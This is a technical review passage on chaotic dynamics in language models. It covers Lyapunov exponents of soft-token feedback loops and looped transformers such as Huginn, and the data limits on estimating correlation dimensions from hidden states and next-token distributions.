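### Predictions that tested the analysis

Periodic windows lie between the chaotic settings, and in these windows the loop repeats a short text such as "is it". Jones used them to test whether the model behaves like simpler chaotic maps.

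One test concerns period doubling. If we gradually raise the 2.5 in the logistic map 2.5x(1−x), the fixed point gives way to an orbit of period 2 at 3, then to period 4 at about 3.449 and period 8 at about 3.544. The distance between successive doublings shrinks each time, and the ratio of one distance to the next approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692. The same constant applies to a large class of maps. Jones followed a period-3 loop through nine doublings and found these ratios:

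| Ratio | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 14.93 | 3.124 | 4.4988 | 4.6208 | 4.6618 | 4.6673 | 4.6688 |

Another test used the model's derivatives to predict how long the loop would linger near an orbit that had just disappeared. At a certain steering strength, a stable periodic orbit meets an unstable one and both vanish. Just beyond that point, the state still moves very slowly through the region where they used to be. If u is its position along the slow direction and ε is the distance past the vanishing point, then one turn of the former orbit moves it to approximately

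$$u' = u + a\varepsilon + bu^2$$

The constants a and b come from the network's first and second derivatives, with no fitting. For one orbit, the formula predicted that the state would cross the region in 144, 71, 34 and 14 turns at four values of ε, and the model took exactly that many.

Jones then tested four new orbits and wrote down every forecast before running the trajectories. Forecasts from a continuous version of the formula came within one turn of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases. This version was the secondary forecast in the first half of the test and became the main one only after those results were known. All six misses were on the same orbit, with forecasts 3 to 5 percent off the measured times.

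Jones also proved that three of the periodic orbits exist and attract nearby states. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range that is certain to contain the exact one. One orbit has period 8. The other two, of periods 2 and 3, coexist at the same setting, so the starting point determines which text the model repeats. For that pair, bounds on the stretching over one or two turns were too weak to prove attraction, but bounds over four and eight turns were sufficient. Like the matrix A, these orbits can stretch a displacement before shrinking it.

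The exponents also predict whether a change in rounding will make two runs diverge. A GPU adds numbers in a different order, and so rounds differently, when the number of inputs it processes together changes. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The two runs' states moved more than 1 percent apart in 190 of the chaotic loops and stayed within 1 percent in 182 of the periodic ones. The text differed near the end of the run in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. When the layout stayed the same, repeated runs matched exactly.

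The chaotic loops separated at about the time their exponents implied. A rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁵ that grows with an exponent of 0.3 per step should reach 1 percent after about 100 steps, and making it ten times smaller should add only about 8 steps. In the threshold generator from the previous section, the same reduction would make separation take ten times as long. But in 16-bit arithmetic, almost all the loops separated within one or two steps, including periodic ones, so this comparison works only at high precision.

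Jones also ran two copies of a chaotic loop and mixed a share c of each copy's output into the other's next input. A small difference between the copies should grow at a rate of λ₁ + ln|1−2c| per step. At three settings with seven values of c each, the measured rates were within 0.051 of this prediction. The formula was less reliable at predicting whether the copies would become identical. At one setting, they became identical near the predicted value of c, but at another they still separated in occasional bursts at values of c above the predicted one.

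### How far this loop is from ordinary generation

An ordinary generator keeps every token it has written, while the soft-token loop keeps only one vector after its prompt. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding with a memory of one token, except where tokens tie. Jones doesn't claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in the same sense.

The printed text can also look periodic when the loop is chaotic. In 65 of 182 chaotic loops along one line of settings, the most probable token repeated in an exact cycle for 2,000 steps, while the underlying probabilities never repeated. For one of these loops, Jones fitted a one-variable map to a single probability measured once per cycle. The fitted map's exponent was 0.647 per cycle, compared with 0.636 for the full model.

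Soft Thinking, a published reasoning method, feeds soft tokens back while keeping the whole context. When Jones changed the batch layout for 256 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's answers changed on 21 percent of them with this method and on 2.3 percent with greedy decoding. But 17.6 percent still changed when the same procedure fed back only the most probable token, so averaging tokens may not be the main cause. In three reasoning models, nearly all the changes occurred on problems where the model reached its length limit. When a model finished a problem in both runs, 3 of 480 soft-token answers changed.

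Whether the loop is chaotic for a given prompt also doesn't predict how well the model answers that prompt normally. On 4,000 multiplication problems, accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower for prompts with chaotic loops, but this difference disappeared once Jones controlled for difficulty.

### Whether extra passes help a looped model

For looped models, the sign of the exponent has a practical use. These models can run for more passes than they did in training, which may improve their answers or ruin them. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on easy puzzles with 16 passes, then tested them on harder ones with up to 128. The puzzles included Sudoku, finding which points in a network are reachable from a given start, and binary addition with long carries.

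They computed the eight largest finite-time exponents with the Benettin method and sorted the models by the largest one. They called a model settling if its largest exponent was below −0.05, drifting if it was above 0.05, and marginal in between. With an exponent of −0.06 per pass, the gap between two nearby trajectories shrinks by a factor of about 2,000 over 128 passes. With an exponent of +0.10, it would grow by a factor of about 360,000 if nothing limited it.

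Adding a penalty to the training objective for the distance that the state moves in its final training pass could switch a model from drifting to settling. The penalty encourages the model to make its answer a fixed point. In the Sudoku model, removing it raised the largest exponent from −0.06 to +0.10. The table gives accuracy on the first difficulty level beyond training, at the best number of passes, and the largest drop from a model's best accuracy at any level after 128 passes.

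| Task | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without | Drop with penalty | Drop without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Reachable points | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Addition, generic loop | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.91 |

The penalty protected the answers on all three tasks but improved the best accuracy on only two. In two other looped architectures, it changed the largest exponent from positive to negative in every run on addition and reachability. Extra passes then did less damage on addition, but accuracy at the first harder level rose in one architecture and fell in the other. On reachability, both architectures had more trouble learning even the training problems.

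Among 164 models that had learned their tasks, none of the 17 settling ones lost more than 0.004 in accuracy through extra passes, while 30 percent of the marginal models and 22 percent of the drifting ones lost more than 0.1. Viakhirev and colleagues explain the settling models' stability by arguing that an answer can't change if the total distance the state has left to travel is smaller than its distance from the nearest state with a different answer. The argument applies equally to wrong answers. A Sudoku model without connections along rows, columns and boxes settled most strongly of all and solved no puzzles. Too strong a penalty also made the exponents very negative, with perfect training accuracy but no success on harder puzzles.

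*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) considers loops that receive the problem only in their starting state. If such a loop converges to a fixed point where the Jacobian's spectral radius is below 1, the influence of the starting state decays exponentially, and the information about the problem is lost with it. Feeding the problem in again at every pass lets each problem have its own fixed point.

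The differences between the exponents were more informative than the largest exponent alone. In the successful Sudoku models, the first and eighth exponents differed by 0.41, whereas in most failures all eight were nearly equal. Over 304 runs, this spread predicted success on harder problems with an AUC of 0.846. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. But training accuracy, which is much easier to measure, had an AUC of 0.851. The spread is more useful among models that settle, where it distinguished those that solved harder problems from those that did not with an AUC of 0.872. Exceptions include models that succeeded on reachability with spreads of only 0.07 to 0.14.

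Viakhirev and colleagues note that they computed eight exponents for states with 256 coordinates. This is enough to show contraction, because in the long run all the remaining exponents are lower than the first. But it isn't enough to determine the Kaplan–Yorke dimension, an estimate of an attractor's dimension from its exponents. They report this dimension as 8 for many runs, but 8 is the highest value that eight exponents can give, so it means "at least 8". They also note that changing the training objective affects more than the exponents, so the experiment doesn't show that the exponents alone determine whether extra passes are safe.

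### Near-zero exponents in repeated self-attention

In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) associate good performance with exponents close to zero. They applied one attention layer repeatedly to a Sudoku puzzle, adding the input C again at every pass:

$$X'=\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(X+\eta\,(C+\mathrm{Attention}(X))\big)$$

RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The number η sets the step size. Tomihari and Karakida varied η, the size of the weights and other settings, and plotted accuracy against the exponents. Only models with normalization reached high accuracy, and their exponents clustered around zero. Models designed to reduce an energy function at every pass had negative exponents and lower accuracy.

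They interpret a near-zero exponent as criticality, a boundary between convergence and instability where signals neither die out nor explode. However, normalization offers a simpler explanation because it both moves exponents toward zero and helps training. Accuracy and near-zero exponents could therefore occur together even if being near the boundary contributes nothing. One could test this by comparing normalized models that have different exponents but equal accuracy on the training puzzles, and checking whether the models with exponents closest to zero do best on harder puzzles.

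The largest exponent of the successful models was slightly positive, at about 0.1, and Tomihari and Karakida also observed sensitivity to small changes in the starting state. Viakhirev and colleagues would class such a model as drifting. But the repeated attention layer became more accurate as Tomihari and Karakida ran it for more passes than in training. If the two groups' exponents are comparable, a positive exponent doesn't always mean that extra passes are harmful.

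These exponents may not be comparable. Tomihari and Karakida informally describe the exponent as the time average of the logarithm of the Jacobian's singular values, which are its stretching factors in a single step. If computed this way, the average can be well above the true exponent, as it was for the matrix A, so a system with a value of 0.1 could still converge. Their models also lack the positional information, masking and feed-forward layers of ordinary transformers.

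### What normalization does to an exponent

Normalization removes any growth that all directions share. Suppose a loop multiplies its state by a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2.9. The exponents are 1.10 and 1.06. If we rescale the state to length 1 after every step, it settles along the first direction, and a small deviation toward the second is multiplied by 2.9/3 at each step, which gives an exponent of −0.03. A matrix with factors of 0.3 and 0.29 has exponents of −1.20 and −1.24, but it also gives −0.03 after rescaling.

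Tomihari and Karakida analyse a simplified loop that rotates its state. Without normalization, each step also lengthens the state. If the rotation term is half as large as the state, the length grows by 12 percent per step and the exponent is 0.11. Normalization cancels this growth, and the state keeps rotating indefinitely. The largest exponent is then zero for a rotation term of any size, so it doesn't show how fast the state rotates.

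Residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, have a similar effect. If the output is small compared with the state, two nearby states stay about the same distance apart, so the exponent is close to zero.

None of this forces an exponent to be zero. The models in Jones's loops normalize their vectors in every layer, and their largest exponents still range from below −1 to 0.88. But in a normalized loop, a value near zero is weak evidence about what the loop computes. The length of each step can add evidence. A settling state and a circling state can both have exponents near zero, but the settling state's steps keep getting shorter while the circling state's steps stay the same length.

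### Conflicting results for Huginn

Huginn is a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that applies the same block repeatedly and feeds its input back in at every pass. Researchers disagree about whether its state converges.

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* compares Huginn with Ouro-1.4B, another looped language model, and reports that Huginn converges in all dimensions while Ouro is mildly chaotic over the measured number of passes. In both models, some layers expand differences and others compress them, and these effects almost cancel. The balance involves 25 components in Ouro, while in Huginn it is between the component that adds the input and the first block after it. From early in training onward, Huginn's largest exponent was stable across the eight checkpoints measured.

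Viakhirev and colleagues found the opposite. They followed Huginn's hidden state for 2,585 tokens, and none of the trajectories settled. The average stretch factor was 1.000 ± 0.003 per pass, which corresponds to an exponent of zero. They acknowledge that normalization would partly explain this value, so they base their conclusion on step length instead. The state's steps did not get shorter, even after the model's answer had stopped changing.

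*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that compressing Huginn's stored attention data to two bits per number caused an error 346 times smaller when the program stored only the change since the previous pass. In Ouro, the same method reduced the error by a factor of only 10. The large gain in Huginn suggests that its successive passes produce very similar data. However, in 9 of 64 text sequences, a middle pass expanded disturbances in at least one direction. Jones, who also examined Huginn, found convergence and an oscillatory instability but no chaos.

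| Study | Quantity measured in Huginn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* | Growth of small differences | Convergence in all dimensions |
| Viakhirev and colleagues | Movement of each token's state | No trajectory settles |
| *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* | Change in stored attention data, and expansion within single passes | Small changes, with expansion in 9 of 64 sequences |
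| Jones | Behaviour of the repeated block | Convergence and oscillation, no chaos |

Some of these results could be true together, because neighbouring trajectories can converge to an orbit along which the state keeps moving. In the logistic map with 3.2 in place of 4, the state settles into alternating between 0.513 and 0.799. The exponent is −0.92, so nearby starts converge quickly, but every step still has a length of 0.286. A similar cycle in Huginn would give negative exponents and steps that never shrink, and it would fit the oscillation that Jones found. But slow circling is unlikely for most tokens, because Viakhirev and colleagues found that only about two of the 2,585 trajectories made more than one full turn around their centres.

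The choice of state could also matter. The attention data are computed from the hidden state by matrices that can discard some directions, so the data may barely change while the hidden state keeps moving. A single token's trajectory is only part of the complete state, which includes all token positions.

When an exponent is near zero, a short run can't distinguish very slow convergence from none. At −0.003 per pass, for example, a gap shrinks by only 9 percent in 32 passes. Step lengths have different limitations, because they depend on how we measure distance and can stop shrinking when they reach the size of rounding errors.

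If every pass shrank all distances by at least a fixed percentage, each step would be shorter than the one before by at least that percentage, so the complete state could not keep moving as far on every pass. To resolve the conflict, researchers could run the same prompts for several hundred passes in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic and record the exponents and step lengths for all token positions. Repeating the measurement with different numbers of discarded passes would show whether early movement accounts for the disagreement.

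Huginn's answers can deteriorate with more passes, whichever account of its state is right. Viakhirev and colleagues tested it on addition with carries and found that accuracy fell from 69 percent after 8 passes to zero after 32 or more, when the model gave the same wrong token for every input. They then trained a small add-on to keep the state after many passes close to the original model's state after 8. This raised accuracy at copying digits after 128 passes from zero to 100 percent, although the add-on hadn't been trained on that task. But it never raised accuracy above the best result the original model achieved at any number of passes.

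## How many states a dimension or exponent estimate needs

Jones could run a feedback loop for 100,000 steps and compute its exponents from derivatives. Studies of ordinary text generation usually have a single recording, which ends when the model finishes its answer, after a few thousand tokens at most. Estimating a dimension or an exponent from that recording requires recorded vectors that determine the model's state, and enough of them that some lie close together.

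### Rebuilding a state from one measured quantity

Wolf and colleagues built their states from a single measured quantity with a delay embedding. This can work because several measurements together reveal what one leaves out: two angles of a pendulum, measured a moment apart, also give the speed and direction of its swing. In general, a delay embedding groups m values of a measured quantity y, taken at intervals of τ, into one vector:

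$$R(t)=\big[\,y(t),\;y(t-\tau),\;\dots,\;y(t-(m-1)\tau)\,\big]$$

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that for almost any smooth measurement of a deterministic system, these vectors form a faithful copy of the system's states if m is greater than 2d, where d is the number of dimensions those states occupy. The copy fails if two different states map to the same point. A tangled curve on a flat sheet usually crosses itself, but in three dimensions a slight shift separates the strands, so a curve (d = 1) needs m = 3. Bradley and Kantz explain that later work showed d can be the dimension of the attractor alone, which may be much smaller than the whole system's.

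The theorem allows almost any delay, but the choice matters with real data. If τ is very short, the m values in each vector are nearly equal, so the vectors lie close to a diagonal line and noise hides their differences. If τ is very long, the reconstruction of a chaotic system folds over on itself. Analysts often choose the delay at which the measurements' autocorrelation first reaches zero, or the delay at the first minimum of their mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence.

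An analyst can choose m, the number of coordinates in each vector, with the method of false nearest neighbours. They find each vector's nearest neighbour, add one more coordinate, and check whether the pair is still close. Pairs that looked close only because m was too small will separate. The analyst raises m until few pairs separate, but noise separates pairs too. Raising m also makes errors spread further, because one bad measurement spoils m vectors. Bradley and Kantz warn that no method guarantees the right choice, and they recommend comparing several methods.

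An embedding with too many coordinates can produce exponents that the system doesn't have. A system with d dimensions has d exponents, but a program that fits local linear rules in m dimensions returns m. Sauer, Tempkin and Yorke derived the extra exponents for some noise-free cases in 1998. For example, if we plot each value of the logistic map against the next, the points lie on a parabola. A small displacement of size ε along the parabola has a part proportional to ε along the tangent and a part proportional to ε² in the direction of the bend. Each step of the map multiplies ε by the slope and ε² by the slope squared. The fitted rules therefore have two exponents, the true one of ln 2, or 0.69, and a spurious one of 2 ln 2, or 1.39.

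For a two-dimensional system with exponents α and β, a five-dimensional reconstruction adds three spurious exponents, 2α, 2β and α + β. *Spurious Lyapunov Exponents Computed Using the Eckmann-Ruelle Procedure* proves a convergence theorem for this case. In real data, noise usually hides the tiny ε² terms, and Bradley and Kantz note that the predicted values rarely appear. The program still returns one exponent for each of the m reconstruction dimensions, but the analyst can't identify the spurious ones by their values.

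### When the recording has thousands of coordinates

Packard and colleagues, who proposed state reconstruction in 1980, suggested that any set of quantities can be used if it labels every state uniquely and smoothly. A hidden state in the model that Jaca and colleagues studied already has 1,536 coordinates, so delay coordinates might seem unnecessary.

However, the newest token's vector is only part of the model's state, so the labels aren't unique. At the model's input, every occurrence of "the" has the same vector, whatever text came before. Later layers mix in context, but Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that a single hidden state is still only a projection of the full state. They compare their sliding windows of successive vectors to delay coordinates.

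Such a window is limited by its length. Sixteen successive vectors at the input are the same for two texts that differ only in the seventeenth most recent token, although the model's attention can still use that token. Takens' theorem also concerns a fixed system that keeps returning to the same set of states, and a text generator with an ever-growing context doesn't do that.

Having many coordinates also makes local rules hard to fit. A linear rule in 1,536 dimensions needs at least 1,536 neighbours to determine it. In a recording of 3,096 tokens, that is about half of all the states, so the fit isn't local.

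### The correlation dimension

The dimension of an attractor, in the words of Theiler's review *Estimating the Fractal Dimension of Chaotic Time Series*, "counts the effective number of degrees of freedom". Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced the most widely used way to estimate it in 1983. For N states, Grassberger (2007), in *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, defines the correlation sum as the share of pairs that are closer than a distance ε:

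$$C(\varepsilon)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\,\#\{\,i<j:\ \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert<\varepsilon\,\}$$

If the points are spread evenly along a line, halving ε halves C(ε), the share of pairs closer than ε, and if they fill a square, it cuts C(ε) to a quarter. In general, C(ε) is proportional to ε to the power D for small ε, where D is the correlation dimension. On a log-log plot of C(ε) against ε, D is the slope of the straight part of the curve. D is about 1.21 for the Hénon map, whose attractor has gaps at every scale.

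Shuffling the states leaves the correlation sum C(ε) unchanged, unless the analyst uses a Theiler window to exclude pairs that are close in time. A low correlation dimension therefore can't show by itself that each state determines the next.

### The Eckmann–Ruelle limits

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, derived simple limits on what N points can show. There are about N²/2 pairs. If the power law holds up to the attractor's full width L, the number of pairs closer than ε is about

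$$\frac{N^2}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\right)^{D}$$

A straight line on the plot is convincing only if it covers a reasonable range of distances. Suppose we ask for a factor of ten, or one decade. There must then be at least one pair closer than L/10, so N²/2 must be at least 10 to the power D. If we ignore the factor of two, this gives

$$D\;\le\;2\log_{10}N$$

Estimating an exponent takes more data than estimating a dimension, because a typical state must have a close neighbour. The expected number of neighbours within L/10 is N/10^D, so N must be at least 10^D. This is roughly the square of the number of points needed to estimate a dimension.

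With 3,096 tokens, the context window in *Chaos in reason*, we can estimate a dimension no higher than about 7, and an exponent only if the system's dimension is no higher than about 3.5. These limits fall to 3.6 and 1.8 for the 64 states from the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and to 1.6 and 0.8 for six latent reasoning steps. If a text's hidden states had a dimension of 6.5, estimating an exponent from recorded neighbours would take about 3 million tokens. The limits don't apply to exponents computed from derivatives, because that method doesn't use neighbours.

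The factor of ten is a convention and is arguably too strict. For 3,096 random points in a ten-dimensional unit cube, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, the share of pairs closer than r is (2r − r²)¹⁰. Fewer than one pair is closer than 0.1, as the limit implies, but about ten pairs are closer than 0.15. A line fitted from 0.15 to 0.5 has a slope of about 8.3, which is above the supposed maximum of 7 but comes from only half a decade of distance. The slope is below the true value of 10 because points near the cube's faces have fewer neighbours.

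The same example shows why the limit can be too lenient. One close pair is not enough to fit a line, and the effect of the faces means that even a full decade may not follow a clean power law. Other rules require more points:

| Rule for the number of points | Points needed for D = 6.5 | Highest D for 3,096 points | For 20,000 | For 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckmann and Ruelle, 10 to the power D/2 | 1,800 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
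| 10 to the power 2 + 0.4D | 40,000 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Hong and Hong, √2 × 5.24 to the power D | 67,000 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Smith, 42 to the power D | 36 billion | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The second rule appears in *Estimating fractal dimensions*, a review by Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues (2021), and the third comes from Hong and Hong's *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations* (1994). Smith's rule gives a very pessimistic minimum. *Estimating the Fractal Dimension, K_2-entropy, and the Predictability of the Atmosphere* cites a satisfactory estimate for the Hénon map from 2,000 points, far fewer than one published formula required, and notes that the number needed depends on the attractor. But Bradley and Kantz point out that reconstructing the states from a single quantity takes many more points than recording them directly. Wolf and colleagues needed 65,536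 points for an attractor of dimension 3.6, about 16 times the Eckmann–Ruelle minimum.

An estimate near or above Eckmann and Ruelle's limit may reflect the length of the recording, and an estimate well below it still needs other checks.

### Why distances bunch together in high dimensions

With many independent coordinates, the distances may not span even one decade for a fit. High-dimensional random vectors are all nearly the same distance apart, as in the earlier example of 768-dimensional noise, because two vectors would have to match in hundreds of coordinates at once to be much closer. Among 3,096 Gaussian vectors of the same kind with 1,536 coordinates, nearly all of the 4.8 million distances lie between 50 and 61, which is less than a tenth of a decade.

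The correlation curve for these vectors is steep, with a slope of about 240 near the ten closest pairs, but this is far below the true dimension of 1,536. The slope reflects the number of points and the narrow spread of distances. Hidden states from a text have unequal variances and correlated coordinates, so their distances spread more widely, and that alone will lower the slope.

Reducing the data to a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most, gives a wider range of distances, but the reduction itself can cause a low dimension estimate. If an analyst keeps three components, the reduced data can't have more than three dimensions, even if the original data were noise in 1,536 dimensions.

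Preserving a high percentage of the variance doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the first three components hold 99 percent of the variance, and the remaining 1 percent is noise spread evenly over a thousand others. In the full space, the noise keeps almost every pair at least a tenth of the typical distance apart, because distance is proportional to the square root of variance. Removing the noise lets pairs come much closer, and a long straight line with a slope near 3 can appear. Dropping the small components can be reasonable in a laboratory recording, where they may be instrument noise, but in a language model they are part of the computation, and later layers may use them.

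John Marstrand proved that almost every random projection of a set onto m dimensions preserves its dimension, provided m is at least as large as that dimension. His theorem doesn't guarantee the same for estimates from finite samples, because it applies to complete sets, or for projections onto principal components, because those aren't random directions. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, tested a related reduction on vectors of next-token probabilities, summing the coordinates in groups. Reducing 151,643 coordinates to 10,000 barely changed the estimate, from 5.92 to 5.81. With 1,000 coordinates it rose to 6.38, and with 300 to 6.77, although in theory seven coordinates would be enough. They also found that random projections introduced significant bias.

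### Noise that has a finite dimension

Independent noise fills every available dimension, so its estimated dimension keeps rising as the analyst adds coordinates. Researchers long took an estimate that stopped rising as evidence of deterministic chaos, but Osborne and Provenzale showed in 1989 that estimates for some random signals also stop rising.

In a random walk with many coordinates, distance grows with the square root of time, so two states are closer than ε step lengths only if they are fewer than about ε² steps apart. Among N states, the number of such pairs is proportional to Nε². The dimension is the exponent of ε, so it is 2 however many coordinates the walk has. Osborne and Provenzale studied a wider class of noise, in which the power at frequency f falls as f to the power −α. For α between 1 and 3, the dimension is 2/(α − 1), which gives 2 for a random walk (α = 2) and about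 6.5 for noise with α = 1.31.

These dimensions correctly describe the paths' shapes, but they aren't evidence of a deterministic rule. In the random walk, all the pairs of points that are close in space are also close in time. Theiler argued in reply that a good algorithm need not make this mistake. A Theiler window removes the pairs that produce the false scaling, and a long enough stationary recording will contain genuine returns to compare.

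Researchers in other fields have had to withdraw or dispute claims of low dimension. Datseris and colleagues describe the controversy over "climate attractors", in which researchers wrongly claimed that the whole climate system had a dimension of about 3. They also applied a newer method, based on extreme value theory, to stock market prices, and it gave low dimensions that passed as significant under four different checks. In hydrology, *On embedding dimensions and their use to detect deterministic chaos* calculates how much data such estimates need and concludes that the available records contain too little. It finds no sign of low-dimensional chaos in the humidity, rainfall and runoff series it examines.

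### The last-layer dimension in *Chaos in reason*

Jaca and colleagues computed correlation sums for hidden states after the first and last layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and for a set of random vectors. The first-layer curve resembled the random one, apart from an effect of repeated tokens. The last-layer curve had a scaling region, which they consider consistent with low-dimensional deterministic chaos. The estimated dimension changed with the distance measure, so they treat it as an indicator of structure and don't state a value in the text.

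They emphasize that this dimension is orders of magnitude below the model's 1,536 coordinates, but the recording is so short that such a gap is almost inevitable. A recording of at most 3,096 states can't show a dimension above about 7 over one decade of distance, and 7 is less than 1 percent of 1,536. *Qualitative dynamics of wavepackets in turbulent jets* (2016) draws the Eckmann–Ruelle limit on its plot of estimated dimensions and treats values above it as unphysical. Plotting the same limit for the language-model result, and stating the number of states, would help readers judge it.

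Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because their curve is so steep that almost any structured data will look low-dimensional beside it. An appendix to *Chaos in reason* illustrates this with the model's embedding matrix, a fixed table of about 150,000 token vectors. The table has no dynamics, but its estimated dimension is also substantially lower than that of random vectors.

Repeated tokens could account for some of the scaling. In the first layer, two occurrences of the same token have almost identical vectors. If 1% of pairs are same-token pairs, the correlation sum can't fall below 0.01 until ε is tiny, so the curve has a flat stretch. By the last layer, different contexts have moved these vectors apart by widely varying distances, which can turn the flat stretch into a slope. The published formula includes all pairs. Recomputing the curve without same-token pairs, and with a Theiler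 window, would show how much of the scaling region remains.

Jaca and colleagues also had the model choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, at a temperature of 0.6. The last-layer scaling broke down, while the first layer hardly changed. They conclude that randomness suppresses the chaotic dynamics. However, small models often repeat phrases under greedy decoding, and repeated phrases produce close pairs in the last layer, so the result could mean only that the sampled text repeated itself less. Comparing texts with equal amounts of repetition would test this.

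### Recurrence plots with a fixed number of marks

A recurrence plot is a picture of a trajectory, with time on both axes and a mark wherever the states at two times are close. A diagonal line means that two stretches of the trajectory stay close to each other for a while. A periodic system gives long, evenly spaced diagonals, and the chaotic Lorenz system gives many shorter ones.

The first-layer plots in *Chaos in reason* consist mostly of isolated marks, while the last-layer plots contain many short diagonals of varying length. Jaca and colleagues take the diagonals as a sign of positive Lyapunov exponents because nearby stretches seem to stay together for a time and then separate. They set each plot's distance threshold so that it marked 3 or 5 percent of all pairs.

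If every recurrence plot marks the same percentage of pairs as close, plots from different layers are easier to compare, but marks will appear even in data that never return near an earlier state. For random vectors with 1,536 coordinates, the closest 3 percent of pairs by cosine distance include vectors 87 degrees apart, which is almost a right angle. Each plot should therefore state its threshold as a fraction of the typical distance between states.

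Short diagonals also occur by chance. If 3 percent of the pairs among 3,096 independent states are marked at random, more than a hundred diagonal lines will be at least three marks long. Slowly changing noise produces many more. If each mark has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, an eighth of the lines will be four or more marks long, and line lengths will vary widely even though there is no chaos.

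Repeated wording in the text can also explain the short diagonals. If a phrase of eight tokens appears twice, the hidden states for the two occurrences can form a diagonal eight marks long, which ends when the wording changes. Jaca and colleagues found that stripes and grids in some plots came from numbered lists and repeated templates, and that blocks along the main diagonal often matched changes of topic. These plots can therefore help find repetition and topic shifts in a layer's activations. Connecting the short diagonals to an exponent would require showing that they persist after repeated wording is removed, and that noise with the same correlations doesn't produce them.

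### The dimension of a text as a model reads it

The longest recordings come from Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*. They gave a language model an existing book and recorded its probabilities for the next word at each position. Each state is thus a probability distribution over the vocabulary, not a hidden state, and a human author determines the order of the words. They measured the distance between distributions p and q with the Fisher–Rao distance, which is an angle:

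$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_w\sqrt{p(w)\,q(w)}$$

They used 150,000 words from each of 144 books in four languages, with up to 512 words of context for each prediction. They dropped positions where one word had a probability of at least one half. For *Don Quixote*, the remaining positions gave a dimension of 6.42. Without this filter, the slope at small distances fell below 2, which they attribute to simple patterns around individual words such as commas.

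The estimated dimension averaged 6.39 over 80 English books, with a standard deviation of 0.40. German books averaged 5.84, Chinese 6.81 and Japanese 7.30. The average hardly depended on model size. For *Don Quixote*, the straight part of the curve spans more than six powers of ten in the share of close pairs. At a slope of 6.42, this corresponds to about a factor of ten in distance, which is the range Eckmann and Ruelle assumed. Their upper limit for a dimension estimated from 150,000 points is 10.4. The estimates also stabilize as the text gets longer. This is much stronger evidence of a measurable dimension than a few thousand hidden states can provide.

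The comparisons are also better. Shuffling the words of the English books raised the average to 13.0, so word order matters. Randomizing the model's weights raised it to about 80, and uniform random distributions gave more than 100. All three values are above the limit, so they show only that the dimension is too high to measure. A Barabási–Albert network grows by a random process in which well-connected points attract more connections, yet its growth gave a dimension of 2.00. So a finite dimension is not a sign of determinism here either. Du and Tanaka-Ishii don't claim it is, and they describe language as a stochastic system.

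They also note that the next-word distribution is a projection of the complete state, which would be the probabilities of all possible continuations. They prove that this projection preserves the dimension when each word depends only on the one before. Real text has longer memory, so they treat 6.5 as a lower bound.

Their 2025 paper uses shorter texts and the simpler Euclidean distance between vectors of log-probabilities. Over the first 20,000 tokens of 60 philosophy articles, well-trained models again gave dimension estimates near 6.5. This agreement between different distances is reassuring. Only 3 of the 180 estimates that Du and Tanaka-Ishii list for three models are above the Eckmann–Ruelle limit of 8.6.

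The fits cover a much narrower range, however. To keep texts of different lengths comparable, each fit starts at the ten closest pairs and stops when the number of pairs reaches about half the number of tokens. For 20,000 tokens, the number of pairs increases a thousandfold, but at a slope of 6.5 the distances increase by a factor of only 2.9.

The fit also uses only about 10,000 of the 200 million pairs. A text of 20,000 tokens has about 20,000 pairs of immediate neighbours, so pairs close in time could dominate the fit. The paper reports that small distances mostly identify local "skips", where leaving out a word or so would hardly change what follows. The formula has no Theiler window, which would exclude pairs close in time. Adding one would show whether the value of 6.5 depends on those pairs.

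Du and Tanaka-Ishii tested whether one vector per token is enough by joining three or five successive vectors into one, as in a delay embedding, and recomputing the curves for a text. The slopes stayed about the same at small distances but rose at large ones, which they attribute to accumulated noise. With independent noise, joining three vectors would triple the slope at small distances, so the nearly unchanged slopes there are evidence against such noise. But five tokens are only a small part of the 512-token context, so the test can't show that the vectors contain all the information the model retains from its context.

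The statistic may be most useful for comparing texts, which doesn't require an exact dimension. Explicitly repetitive text averaged 1.83, and program code about 5. For 20 general questions, normal answers averaged 5.04, compared with 3.80 for repetitive answers, 3.96 for incoherent ones and 4.51 for bland ones. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was lower for repetitive and bland answers than for normal ones, but higher for incoherent ones.

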